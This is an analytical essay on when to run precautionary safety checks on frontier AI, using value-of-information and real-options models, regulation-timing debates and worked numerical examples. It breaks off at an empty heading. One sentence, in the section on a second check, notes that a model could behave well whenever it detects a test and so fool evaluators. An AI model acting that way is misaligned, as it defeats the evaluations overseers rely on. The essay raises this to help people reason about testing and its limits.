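# Value-of-Information and Real-Options Models for Timing Precautionary Checks on Frontier AI

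## The dilemma of checking early or late

Frontier AI systems are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. A company that builds one can test it for danger before training, during training, before release, or once the public is using it. Early on, the company can still change or abandon the whole project, but it has little to test. Later it has a finished model and a record of how people use it, but by then some of the harm may have happened and some steps may be irreversible. This timing problem is decades older than frontier AI, and so are two methods that can help with it. Value-of-information analysis estimates the value of what a test could reveal, and real-options analysis estimates the value of keeping a decision open.

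### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge described this dilemma in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. Society can still control a technology while it is young, but nobody knows enough about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time the effects are plain, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

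Knowledge of a technology's effects comes late because it comes from use. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, young technologies are still changing, and their effects show only as people build them into products, deploy them widely and come to rely on them. The process that produces the evidence therefore also makes the technology harder to control. A developer may learn things about a model from a month of public use that no laboratory test would reveal, but by then more customers depend on it.

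Collingridge called the loss of control entrenchment. Technologies come to depend on one another until changing one means changing many. Liebert and Schmidt's *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010) compares a technology at that stage to a train that keeps to its track. In one of Collingridge's examples, energy planners forecast generous growth in demand and built power stations to meet it. Consumers adjusted to the plentiful supply, and demand grew as forecast. Evidence that arrives after a large commitment can therefore be partly a product of that commitment. Collingridge also studied high-rise housing, nuclear power, irrigation schemes and the US space shuttle, and found that mistakes cost most where a technology has long lead times, large units, heavy capital costs and specialised infrastructure. Frontier AI has at least the last two. It also has an advantage over nuclear power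 stations, because a company that runs a model on its own computers can switch it off in minutes.

Liebert and Schmidt identify three assumptions in the dilemma: that a technology develops from an early to a late phase, that knowledge of its effects is missing in the early phase, and that control comes from outside actors such as governments. They doubt that any of these holds for modern research, which pursues practical purposes from the start, so assessors can examine those purposes before any product exists. This is a fair point about technologies whose dangers follow from their purposes, but it helps less with frontier AI, where the worry is often about an ability that nobody intended to create.

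*If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) notes that Collingridge did not think the dilemma insurmountable. Genus and Stirling complain that later writers cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with his remedies, which make up much of his book. Collingridge advised decision makers to keep several technical options alive and to prefer decisions with a low "control cost", the cost of applying a remedy if the decision proves mistaken. Where nobody can estimate that cost in advance, he advised choosing options with low fixed costs, so that a mistake wastes less. He also advised them to keep monitoring a technology after it is entrenched. He saw competition between firms or countries as an obstacle to all this because it narrows the options people will consider.

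Writers on AI policy have adopted the dilemma almost unchanged. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) pairs it with the "pacing problem", the inability of legal institutions to keep up with technical change, and cites work on generative AI in which many risks became apparent only after wide deployment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues with contributions from more than 100 experts, calls the problem the "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that do not work, and those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. This version makes the risk of acting early clearer than Collingridge's does. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) draws on the history of internet governance to warn that the opportunity to set up effective rules may not last indefinitely.

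AI companies now discuss timing in similar terms. On November 30, 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued in *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) that their proposal would require developers to have safeguards in place before each step up in capability. But a step up can mean starting a training run, first letting the company's own staff use a model, or releasing it, and a developer knows very different things at each point.

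### Five stages of an AI project

Collingridge was not very specific about what "early" and "late" meant, as Liebert and Schmidt remark in a note. The terms can be defined more precisely for a frontier AI project, because it passes through steps that most developers would recognise. Two other terms help describe these steps. A model's weights are the numbers that store what it has learned, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights that the developer saves partway through training.

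| Stage | What the developer knows | What stopping can still prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | The developer has plans and results from earlier models, but no new model to test. | Stopping prevents all the harm the project could do, because the model does not exist. |
| At an interim checkpoint during training | Testers can examine a half-trained model and see which abilities are emerging. | Stopping prevents the abilities that further training would add, and nobody is using the model yet. |
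| After training, before internal use | Testers can examine the finished model, though only under test conditions. | Stopping keeps the model away from staff and company systems, though a thief could still copy the weights. |
| Before public release | The developer also knows how the model behaved in the daily work of its own staff. | Stopping prevents harm from outside use, but does not undo harm inside the company. |
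| After release | The developer can observe real users, including malicious ones. | Stopping ends the use of a model on the company's own computers, but cannot recall weights that others have downloaded. |

Internal use separates the third stage from the fourth because a model that writes code or runs experiments for its developer can do damage before any customer sees it. A project can be at two stages at once, as when a company gives selected customers early access or keeps training a model after its release. Still, evidence generally accumulates from one stage to the next (middle column), while the power to prevent harm shrinks (right-hand column).

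### The basic terms

Buying a house involves the same kind of decision on a smaller scale, and it can illustrate all the terms that the analysis needs.

A *check* is a test or review whose result can change whether an AI project goes ahead. A safety test whose result could not delay or stop the project is not a check, however thorough it is. Similarly, a house survey is a check only if the buyer would withdraw on bad news.

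A *commitment* is a step that is costly or impossible to undo. For the buyer, it is signing the contract. For an AI developer, the clearest example is releasing a model's weights for anyone to download.

*Remaining control* is the share of the possible harm that stopping at a given stage would still prevent. Suppose the buyer has paid a nonrefundable deposit of a tenth of the price and then learns that the house is worthless. Walking away still saves the other nine-tenths, so remaining control is 0.9. Once the buyer has paid in full, with no claim against the seller, remaining control is 0.

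The *value of information* is how much better the expected outcome is when a decision can depend on a piece of information. The expected outcome is the average of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. In an invented example, a house is worth £10,000 more to a buyer than it costs if its foundations are sound, but there is a one in ten chance that they are bad, in which case the purchase loses £40,000. Buying without a survey has an expected gain of £5,000, so a buyer who cares only about the average would go ahead. A survey that always detected bad foundations would let the buyer avoid the bad purchase, which raises the expected gain to £9,000. The survey is therefore worth £4,000, before its fee.

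A survey that sometimes misses bad foundations, as real ones do, is worth less than £4,000. Even a flawless survey is worth nothing for this decision if it comes the day after the buyer has paid in full, because it can no longer change what the buyer does. A gain in either accuracy or timing can therefore be cancelled by a loss in the other.

A *real option* is the right, but not the obligation, to take or abandon a major step later. For example, a house buyer might pay the seller a small fee to hold the house for a month at an agreed price. If the council then announces a motorway past the garden, the buyer can walk away and lose only the fee. The name comes from finance, where an option is the right to buy or sell a share at a fixed price. A developer that has finished a model but not published the weights holds a real option, since it can still publish next month if the evidence is good.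 Once it publishes the weights, it cannot take them back. This asymmetry is the reason to treat publishing and waiting differently even when they look equally attractive today.

### Where the two tools come from

The value of information is a concept from decision analysis, which applies probability and a measure of how good or bad outcomes are to practical choices. Smith and von Winterfeldt (2004), in *Decision Analysis in Management Science*, trace the field's roots to Daniel Bernoulli and Thomas Bayes in the eighteenth century. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage extended the theory to cases where the probabilities are not given, by treating them as a person's degrees of belief. This extension is important for frontier AI because analysts could hardly estimate the chance of a catastrophe by counting past ones. They can use their degrees of belief instead, though the result is only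 as good as those beliefs.

At Harvard, Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer turned this theory into a working method. In *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961), they aimed to make it usable for the economics of sampling, where a typical problem is how many items a buyer should inspect before accepting a batch. Each inspection costs money and is worthwhile only if it might change what the buyer does. A developer deciding how long to test a model has the same problem with higher stakes.

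Ronald Howard gave the field its name in a 1966 paper. According to INFORMS's *Engineering Good Decisions* (2026), a tribute by former colleagues, the idea began at a seminar for General Electric, when a participant asked whether Howard's teaching could help with a decision about nuclear waste. Howard's group later advised the US government on whether to seed hurricanes to weaken them. Both problems resemble the AI case more closely than batch inspection does, because the decision is large, the evidence is thin, and nobody can repeat the decision many times to see how it turns out on average.

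Real-options analysis draws on a separate line of work, the economics of irreversible choices. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, concluded that uncertainty about an activity's environmental costs calls for some restriction of the activity in certain important cases. Henry published *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets* the same year. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, give the conditions under which delay can be the best choice even when waiting has a cost: the future benefits are uncertain, the investment is irreversible, and the investor may learn more about the benefits by waiting. Economists use the term quasi-option value for the gain from being able to use later information, given that one has not yet committed. The 1974 result covers all-or-nothing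 choices, such as whether to publish a model's weights. How far it extends to choices of degree, such as how many users to admit, has been disputed since the 1980s.

A simple theorem connects the two lines of work. The notes *Sequential Decisions* explain that if a person can postpone a final decision to see the result of a free experiment, and the result might change the decision, then postponing is strictly better. A developer would therefore run every useful check on an AI before each commitment if checks were free, but they take staff time and computing power, and they delay any good the model would do. The theorem also leaves out the difficulty that some of the best evidence about a model comes only from using it, so a developer has to give up some control to get that evidence.

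Neither the earliest nor the latest check is automatically best. A review before training happens while the developer still has full control, but it may be little better than a guess. A study of a million users may leave no doubt that a model is dangerous, yet prevent almost no harm if the weights are already on thousands of private computers. The best time to check depends on how quickly the evidence improves compared with how quickly the developer loses control, so it isn't necessarily in the middle, and a developer may do best to check more than once. Value-of-information and real-options models are both ways to estimate at which stage a check's benefits outweigh its drawbacks.

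## Deciding which commitment is the irreversible one

In frontier AI, at least two parties hold a real option: a legislature that can wait to pass a law and a developer that can wait to release a model. These options conflict, because developers go on releasing models while the legislature waits, and the surest way to make developers wait is to pass a law. Anyone calculating the value of waiting therefore has to decide first whether passing a law or releasing a model is harder to undo.

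### The case for waiting to regulate

Rinehart's essay *The Value of Waiting* (2025), written for the free-market think tank American Enterprise Institute, treats the law as the irreversible commitment. On this view, regulators hold a real option because they can act now or keep the power to act later, when they know more. Anyone judging a new rule should therefore weigh its immediate net benefit against the flexibility it uses up, so a mildly beneficial rule may still be worth postponing. Rinehart argues that when technology increasingly outpaces the law in a young market, the best response is often to wait and see where problems arise.

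The argument depends on laws being hard to undo, and they often are. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) cites the US Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, which tried to get ahead of home taping but was made mostly obsolete almost at once by the personal computer. Its AI example is SB 1047, a California safety bill, vetoed by the governor in 2024, that would have covered only models costing more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had a leading reasoning model and had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run of its base model. If the bill had become law, correcting the threshold would have taken another bill and probably many months.

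Waiting also requires some protection in the meantime. Rinehart answers critics who think society cannot wait by pointing to existing law, including more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other documents that bear on AI, along with discrimination cases, consumer protection and the power to recall products. This answer is reasonable for harms that courts already know how to handle, such as a biased hiring tool, because a lawsuit can stop the tool and compensate its victims.

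It is weaker for new dangers. Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model from Anthropic, found thousands of previously unknown software flaws, and Winter and Bullock think that releasing a similarly capable model to the public without warning would probably have been legal. Rinehart adds that for existential risks, those that threaten humanity's survival, detection is more important than prevention. But detecting a danger helps only while some control remains.

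The legislature's option to stay flexible also burdens companies. Rinehart concedes that it creates regulatory uncertainty for them, and that they want clear rules to reduce that uncertainty.

### The case for waiting to release

If release is the commitment, the same reasoning favours holding models back, because a developer cannot recall published weights, whereas a legislature can repeal a bad law, however slowly. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) that when a harm is irreversible and regulators do not know how large or likely it is, they should buy an "option" to prevent it later. In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008), he counts any precautionary step as buying such an option, even if no money is spent. A developer that holds back a model's weights for three months loses revenue, and the public loses benefits, but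 the developer can still act on whatever it learns in those months.

Farrow (2004), in *Using Risk Assessment, Benefit‐Cost Analysis, and Real Options*, quantifies this kind of precaution by combining the three methods in the title. The result is a threshold for action that depends on the case and its risks, and that is "precautionary" compared with ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Under this approach, a precaution can still be too costly to justify. Farrow applied it to the US Clean Air Act and to genetically modified corn.

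The US National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to discuss any irreversible commitments of resources that a project would involve, and Sunstein notes that courts insist on the review coming before those commitments. For example, an agency has to study a forest before it builds a road through it. A developer that tests a model for safety before publishing its weights would follow the same order.

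Sunstein also warns that "irreversible" can describe almost any loss, because time runs one way. If an oil project starts five years late, people can never recover the use of its oil during those years. Likewise, if a useful AI model is released a month late, its users can't recover that month of use. Calling a loss irreversible therefore proves little until someone shows that the loss is also large. Every option may also involve irreversible losses, as when a country cuts its use of fossil fuels by building nuclear power stations.

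In *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (2018), Sunstein describes precaution as paying "a premium to freeze the status quo" while new information arrives. For frontier AI, the status quo could mean the current law or the current models. Developers can keep changing their models while the law stays the same, and stopping them often requires a new law.

Holding a model back also has little value if the developer learns nothing in the meantime. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) shows that faster adoption is generally favoured if regulators learn about harms from real-world use. A developer that delays a release should be able to say what it expects to learn without public use.

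### Pindyck's two irreversibilities

The economist Robert Pindyck put both kinds of commitment into one model, in which a government decides when to cut pollution. Cutting it has sunk costs. For example, a power company that installs equipment to clean its smoke cannot get its money back if the smoke turns out to be harmless, which is a reason to wait. But pollution lingers, so each year of waiting does damage that no later policy can undo, and this is a reason to act. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis misses both effects because it covers only whether to adopt a policy, not when.

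Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, gives an example with illustrative numbers. A policy to end emissions of a pollutant costs $2 billion, all of it sunk. Each ton of the pollutant does $20 of damage for every year it remains in the environment. At a 4% discount rate, the damage the policy would prevent is worth $2.5 billion today, so adopting it now has a net benefit of $0.5 billion. But in ten years the government will learn whether the yearly damage is $10 or $30 a ton, which are equally likely. The policy would be worth its cost only if the damage is $30.

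A government that waits has an even chance of never paying the $2 billion. If it does pay, it pays ten years later, when each dollar costs 67 cents in today's money. Its expected bill falls from $2 billion to $0.670 billion, a saving of $1.330 billion. But the ten years of extra pollution do $0.824 billion of damage, and the emissions that continue afterwards if the damage proves low add an expected $0.419 billion. Waiting is therefore better than acting now by $0.087 billion, even though acting now is better than never acting.

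Small changes to the example reverse the advice:

| Case | Saving from waiting | Damage from waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | $1.330 billion | $1.243 billion | Wait, by $0.087 billion |
| The pollutant disappears at 1% a year, not 2% | $1.330 billion | $1.492 billion | Act now, by $0.162 billion |
| The government can later recover 90% of the policy's cost | $0.726 billion | $0.824 billion | Act now, by $0.098 billion |
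| Damage will prove to be $0 or $40 a ton, not $10 or $30 | $1.330 billion | $0.824 billion | Wait, by $0.506 billion |

The original margin is narrow because ten years of delay gives up about a third of the preventable damage ($0.824 billion out of $2.5 billion), which leaves remaining control at 0.67. With everything else unchanged, waiting would become the worse choice once it gave up about 38% of that damage.

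The last row shows that more uncertainty does not always call for more precaution. The average damage is still $20 a ton and the policy's cost is still wholly sunk, so the wider range mainly increases the government's regret if it pays for a policy that proves useless. If 90% of the cost were refundable, acting now would still be the better choice under the same increase in uncertainty.

This example does not include catastrophes. Pindyck (2006), in *Uncertainty in Environmental Economics*, reviewed models of global warming and found that those without catastrophes tended to favour waiting. Models with catastrophes could favour earlier and stricter action, but only if the chance of disaster rose strongly with the amount of pollution, since cutting emissions cannot reduce a risk that is the same at every level of emissions. Pindyck cautions that these models mostly assumed catastrophes instead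 of inferring them from evidence, and the same would be true of most models of AI catastrophe.

For AI, the two kinds of irreversibility separate policies that people tend to lump together as "regulation". A rule that developers must test a model before publishing its weights mainly takes staff time and delays release, burdens that end if the legislature repeals the rule, and it guards against a step that nobody can undo. Both features favour acting early. The case for waiting is stronger for a detailed statute on chatbots that companies run on their own computers, because firms would redesign products around it at some expense, while they could switch off a harmful chatbot in minutes. Even a testing rule that places little burden on developers carries some commitment, because governments find it hard to adopt a new policy or to change one already in place, as Pindyck remarks.

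### Radical optionality

Winter and Bullock want to keep the legislature's option open while making sure that it can be used in time. Under their proposal, "radical optionality", a government regulates little for now but spends heavily on information and on its capacity to act. They make four assumptions:

- There is a real possibility that transformative AI, which would change society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution, will arrive within ten years.
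- Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, or how best to govern them.
- A technology with such importance for national security will need some government oversight.
- Governments need years to build the capacity for that oversight.

Most of the proposed measures would give governments more information. Developers would report on their models to a government agency and publish the less sensitive information, and auditors would later verify the developers' compliance. Governments would also protect whistleblowers, test models themselves, share findings with allies and hire more experts than they need today. The burden on developers could be small. Under one abandoned US reporting rule, about five companies would each have had to send roughly one email every few months.

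Other measures make rules easier to adjust. Agencies would decide which models count as "frontier", because they can revise a definition faster than a legislature can amend a statute. Regulators could also write if-then rules, which take effect only when a specified trigger occurs.

The proposal also covers options that governments and developers could lose by accident. A developer that discovers a dangerous ability in a model can still delay release if nobody has stolen the weights, so Winter and Bullock want government help with security. A decision not to regulate can also be a commitment, and they oppose broad federal bans on state AI laws. One such ban, in a 2025 budget bill, would originally have stopped states from enforcing AI laws for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Only 27 bills passed by Congress became law in 2023, so Winter and Bullock think Congress would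 have been unlikely to reverse the ban or replace the state laws soon.

The "radical" part is the budget, which Winter and Bullock would leave almost unlimited. They argue that even if a measure has a 95% chance of being wasted, the other 5% would justify its cost a thousand times over. For that to be true, a successful measure would have to be worth 20,000 times what it cost. This is plausible for a few million dollars that help avert a catastrophe, but less plausible for every measure on the list. The argument also does not help a government choose between two measures that both seem worthwhile.

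A more serious problem is that the capacity may come too late or go unused. Winter and Bullock reply to four other objections, about overzealous regulators, democratic legitimacy, abuse of government power and private alternatives, but this one follows from their own assumptions. If transformative AI could arrive within ten years and capacity takes years to build, a government that starts today might still finish too late. They accept that preparation may at some point stop being sufficient, and that most of it would be redundant if AI progress stalled. Redundancy is a normal risk of buying an option, as it is with insurance. Lateness is worse because the government has paid for an option that it cannot exercise.

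Capacity can also go unused because nobody has the power to act on what it reveals. Most of the proposed measures provide information but not that power, and Winter and Bullock leave out wider emergency powers because they fear governments would abuse them. If-then rules would fill much of the gap if legislators or regulators adopted them before the trigger occurred. Otherwise, an agency could learn that a model was dangerous and then have to wait for Congress to authorize a response.

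### Building options into the rules

A government can also regulate now and design the regulation to keep its options open. Gibson and Tang (2025) take this approach in *Challenges in assessing the impacts of regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, a Harvard Kennedy School working paper. They consider how to assess AI rules when the costs and benefits are very uncertain and the possible harm is close to existential. Because standard cost-benefit analysis works poorly in such cases, they look at real options, the precautionary principle, and break-even analysis, which calculates how large a rule's benefits must be to cover its costs.

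They conclude that policymakers should err on the side of caution but treat a regulation as an investment that comes with options to delay, expand, revise or abandon it. Governments would have to monitor how the rules work and be willing to reopen them. This approach deals with lateness better than radical optionality does, because a rule is already in force when the evidence arrives, but it depends heavily on that willingness to reopen. In Pindyck's original example, the option to reverse the policy is worth nothing unless the government can recover at least 62.5% of the cost, because below that level it would keep the policy after learning that the damage was low. An expiry date or a scheduled review helps only if abandoning the rule would still save a good part of its cost.

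### Five questions to settle first

Suppose a developer plans to publish a model's weights next month, and a legislature is considering a law that would require an outside test first. Both could claim to be protecting an option. We can identify what each would give up by asking five questions.

1. **Who is deciding?** The legislature can choose whether to require the test, and the developer can choose whether to wait without being told to. Advice for one of them may not suit the other.
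2. **What happens if the decision-maker does nothing?** Without the law, the developer may publish. If the legislature had already set up a licensing system, the developer would need permission, and an idle regulator would be blocking the release instead of allowing it.
3. **Which steps are commitments?** Publishing the weights is one. The law may be another, depending on how much companies spend to comply and how hard it is to repeal. A theft of the weights would have much the same effect as publication, although nobody at the company chose it.
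4. **Who bears the loss if a step proves mistaken?** Strangers would suffer much of the harm from a dangerous release, so a developer that counts only its own losses will put too low a value on waiting. An unnecessary test would cost the developer money and deprive users of the model for a while, and legislators may give too little weight to both.
5. **What would reverse each step, and how much would that recover?** Repealing the law would end the cost of future tests, but would not return the time already lost. Nothing would bring back every copy of the weights.

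Given these answers, publication is the harder step to undo, and a narrow testing law with an expiry date seems a reasonable way to keep publication optional. This conclusion could change if another developer had already published an equally capable model, because holding this one back would then prevent little harm, while the delay would still leave users worse off.

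## Calculating what a check is worth at each stage

A developer that has identified its irreversible step still has to decide which checks to run before it. Every check uses resources and produces some errors, and later checks can prevent less harm. Value-of-information analysis combines these factors into one number for each stage.

To illustrate the method, this example uses invented figures, not estimates for a real system. A project has a 5% chance of producing a dangerous AI system. A dangerous system that goes ahead causes a loss of 1,000, and a safe one brings a benefit of 100, in units that could be millions of dollars.

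### Perfect and imperfect information

Going ahead without a check has an expected value of 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 1,000 = 45. Abandoning the project is worth 0, so a developer who cares only about the average outcome would go ahead. Suppose a perfect test could show whether the system is safe before the project started. The developer would go ahead in the 95% of cases where the system is safe and stop in the other 5%, for an expected value of 0.95 × 100 = 95. The expected value of perfect information is the difference, 95 − 45 = 50.

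Langtry, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Rationalising data collection for supporting decision making in building energy systems*, give the general definitions. Let u(d, θ) be the value of decision d when the truth is θ, and let E stand for an average weighted by probability. Then:

- Expected value of perfect information = E[max over d of u(d, θ)] − max over d of E[u(d, θ)]
- Expected value of sample information = E[max over d of E[u(d, θ) given z]] − max over d of E[u(d, θ)]

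In both lines, the first part is the value of deciding later, after learning either the truth or a result z that is only a clue to it. The second part is the value of the best decision available now. A real check gives only a clue, so its worth is the expected value of sample information. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* ties this quantity to a specific dataset, such as a sample of a given size. The worth of "testing" therefore can't be calculated without specifying the test.

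No check can be worth more than perfect information, whose value is easier to calculate, so comparing a check's cost with that value is a quick way to reject bad ideas. *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?* (Srivastava, 2026) applies this method to invented company projects. In one, it rejects a $200,000 trial of an AI agent that issues refunds by itself, because even perfect information about the decision would be worth only $88,629. A real test can also be worth far less than perfect information. In another example, perfect knowledge of how many unsafe actions a company's controls catch is worth $1,139,964, whereas a test with 59 planted unsafe actions is worth $364,648, about a third as much.

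Information that cannot change the decision is worth nothing, like a house survey that arrives after the buyer has paid. If going ahead is the best choice after every possible result, its value averaged over those results equals its value now, so the two parts of the formula cancel.

It is easy to break the principle by calculating a test's value without considering the rules that govern the project. Another of Srivastava's hypothetical projects is a system that issues refunds after a person approves them. A $140,000 trial of the system seems to be worth $335,104, but the company's risk policy forbids the planned expansion whatever the trial finds, so that figure is no reason to pay for the trial. Srivastava recommends redesigning the project first.

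### The formula for one check

Suppose the default is to go ahead, and an alarm from the check stops the project. There are four possible cases:

| Case | Probability | Outcome without the check | Outcome with the check | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous, alarm | p·s | −L | −(1−a)·L | +a·L |
| Dangerous, no alarm | p·(1−s) | −L | −L | 0 |
| Safe, alarm | (1−p)·f | +B | 0 | −B |
| Safe, no alarm | (1−p)·(1−f) | +B | +B | 0 |

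Multiplying each change by its probability, adding them up and subtracting the cost of the check gives its net value:

**p·s·a·L − (1−p)·f·B − c**

The first term is the harm the check is expected to prevent. It is the product of the probability of danger (p), the sensitivity of the check (s), remaining control (a) and the loss from a dangerous system (L). L is net of any good the dangerous system would do. A very low value for any of the four factors makes the term small.

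The second term is the expected benefit lost to false alarms, where f is the false-alarm rate and B is the benefit of a safe system. The last term, c, is the cost of the check, including the benefits lost while waiting for the result.

Doctors have used the same reasoning since the 1970s. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* expresses the expected value of an imperfect diagnostic test as a sum over the same four cases. It follows that a test is worthwhile only when the probability of disease lies between two thresholds, which the paper credits to the physicians Pauker and Kassirer. Below the lower threshold, the doctor should neither test nor treat, and above the upper one, the doctor should treat without testing.

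An AI project also has an upper threshold for the probability of danger, beyond which abandoning the project is better than going ahead unchecked. With the invented figures, this threshold is 9.1% (100 ÷ 1,100). Past that point, the default is to stop and a check is valuable because it can clear a safe system, so the formula above no longer applies.

Tafveez (2026), in *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?*, gave frontier models deployment decisions and the option to look at safety evidence first. The models looked much more often when the possible harm was severe, and less often when looking cost more. But raising the stated probability of a problem from 10% to 70% changed how often they looked by at most 21 percentage points. Probability and loss have equal weight in the formula, so a model that responds to loss but mostly ignores probability will misjudge the value of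 many checks. Some of this insensitivity could be reasonable, though, because above the upper threshold a check becomes less valuable as the probability of a problem rises.

The formula assumes that everyone cares only about average outcomes and that every alarm ends the project. Both simplifications affect the results. In practice, a developer might investigate an alarm, find nothing and carry on after a delay. The loss from a false alarm would then be much smaller than B, which would raise the value of the least accurate checks most.

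### The five stages compared

The running example assumes that as the project advances, the tests become more sensitive and the remaining control decreases. The first two terms of the formula are the harm prevented and the benefit lost.

| Stage | s | f | a | c | Harm prevented | Benefit lost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1 | 10.0 | 9.5 | −0.5 |
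| Interim checkpoint | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.95 | 3 | 23.8 | 7.6 | 13.2 |
| Before internal use | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 4 | 31.9 | 4.8 | 23.1 |
| Before public release | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 5 | 25.5 | 4.8 | 15.8 |
| After release | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.15 | 1 | 7.1 | 1.9 | 4.2 |

The best single check comes before internal use. It raises the expected value of the project from 45 to about 68.

The peak is there because of how fast sensitivity rises compared with how fast control falls. Between the interim checkpoint and the finished model, sensitivity rises by half and control falls by only about a tenth, so waiting makes the check more valuable. Between internal use and public release, sensitivity rises by only 13% while control falls by 29%, so waiting reduces the check's value. After release the test is nearly perfect, but 85% of the harm can no longer be prevented, so even a flawless free test would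 be worth only 7.5.

The check before training is worth little for a different reason. The developer still has full control, but the check raises an alarm for 20% of dangerous projects and 10% of safe ones. Safe projects are 19 times as common in this example, so most alarms are false, and the benefits lost by cancelling safe projects nearly offset the harm prevented. If a false alarm only delayed the project and lost a fifth of its benefit, the same check would be worth 7.1. An alarm from a cheap early review is therefore a better reason to investigate further than to cancel the project.

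A related calculation shows how strong an alarm's evidence must be. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) derives a rule that permits deployment after adversarial testing only if the odds that the model is dangerous are no higher than the loss from a needless delay divided by the loss from deploying an unsafe model. In the running example, these losses are B and a·L, the part of L that stopping would still prevent.

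| Stage | Chance of danger after an alarm | Chance needed to justify stopping | Chance of danger after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 9.5% | 9.1% | 4.5% |
| Interim checkpoint | 24.8% | 9.5% | 2.8% |
| Before internal use | 44.1% | 10.5% | 1.4% |
| Before public release | 47.2% | 14.3% | 0.8% |
| After release | 71.4% | 40.0% | 0.3% |

An alarm before training barely justifies stopping. After release, stopping is worthwhile only if the chance of danger is at least 40%, because stopping achieves little by then. The 40% figure is a little too high, since a company that withdraws a safe model after release has already received some of its benefit. Even the check before public release, which catches 85% of dangerous systems, raises more false alarms than true ones.

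Sensitivity alone is therefore a poor guide to the quality of a check. Kaur gives the example of an attack that succeeds 90% of the time whether the model is safe or dangerous, so a failed attack is no evidence of which it is. In the formula, a check before internal use with s and f both at 0.90 would prevent 38.3 of harm but destroy 85.5 of benefit, so the developer would do better to ignore it.

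Chemical safety offers a close precedent for comparing tests in this way. In *A value of information framework for assessing the trade-offs associated with uncertainty*, Hagiwara, Paoli and colleagues (2022) value toxicity tests by their accuracy, cost and duration. People are often already exposed to a chemical while regulators study it, so each year of testing allows some harm that a rule could have prevented. The researchers therefore count the time needed to run the test, reach a decision and put controls in place. They call the resulting measure the "expected value of delayed sample information". In two simplified examples, they find that timeliness strongly affects a test's value, even when the faster test reduces uncertainty less.

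AI developers could copy the three-part clock. A test that takes a week doesn't help if the board needs a month to act on the result and the model is released before then.

### Running a second check

Adding up the net values in the table would give the wrong total for running every check with a positive value, because the checks test for the same danger and the first one may already have found it.

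If the system passes the check before internal use, the chance that it's dangerous falls from 5% to about 1.4%. An independent check before public release would then prevent 7.0 of expected harm, lose 4.9 to false alarms and cost 5, for a net value of about −3.0. At the planning stage, the net value is about −2.7, because there is an 8.5% chance that the first check will stop the project before the second takes place.

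| Plan | Net value |
|---|---|
| Check before internal use only | 23.1 |
| Check before public release only | 15.8 |
| Both checks, if their values simply added | 38.9 |
| Both checks, calculated in sequence | 20.4 |

No pair of checks in the running example beats the single check before internal use. But the second check would again be worth running if further training, or reports from the company's own staff, raised the chance of danger back above about 2%. Checks for separate dangers, such as help with computer attacks and help with biological weapons, also reduce each other's value much less, so their combined value is closer to the sum of their individual values.

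The calculation assumes that the two checks make independent mistakes, which makes the second look more valuable than it is. A model that behaves well whenever it detects a test could fool both. Kaur warns that an expert who sends a model a hundred probes, each shaped by the last reply, has run one trial, not a hundred. Similar test questions also provide overlapping evidence. In one of Kaur's calculations, with questions in families of 25 and a modest correlation of 0.1 within each family, a test set provides only about 29% as much evidence as the same number of independent questions would.

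When the chance of danger is close to the threshold for stopping, small differences in accuracy can greatly change what a second check is worth. Suppose the check before internal use raises an alarm, and the developer can retest on the spot with a sensitivity of 0.85 and a false-alarm rate of 0.05. If the retest finds nothing, the chance of danger falls from 44.1% to 11.1%, still above the 10.5% threshold for stopping. The developer should therefore stop whatever the retest finds, so the retest is worth nothing. A retest with a sensitivity of 0.95 would be worth about 34 before its cost, because a pass would lower the chance of danger enough for the developer to proceed.

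Two recent rules for deciding when to stop testing leave out part of this reasoning. *AdaStop* (2026), a method for testing neural networks, stops by default when the estimated chance of finding another fault drops below the cost of a test divided by the value of finding a fault. For the second check above, the chance of catching a dangerous system is 1.2% and the ratio is 0.8% (5 ÷ 600), so testing would continue. But the rule has no term for false alarms, and accounting for them here would favor stopping. The rule suits cases where a detected fault is certain to be real.

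*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) gives a stopping rule that ignores costs. Testers continue until a statistical upper limit on the chance of a new kind of failure falls below a threshold chosen in advance, and the method controls the probability of stopping too soon. Hagiwara and colleagues model both a regulator of this type, who acts whenever a risk exceeds a target, and one who balances costs against benefits. A fixed target is easier to enforce and doesn't require anyone to put a price on catastrophe. But somebody still has to choose the target, and a developer that must meet it may spend far more on the last few tests than they are worth.

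### Buying control instead of information

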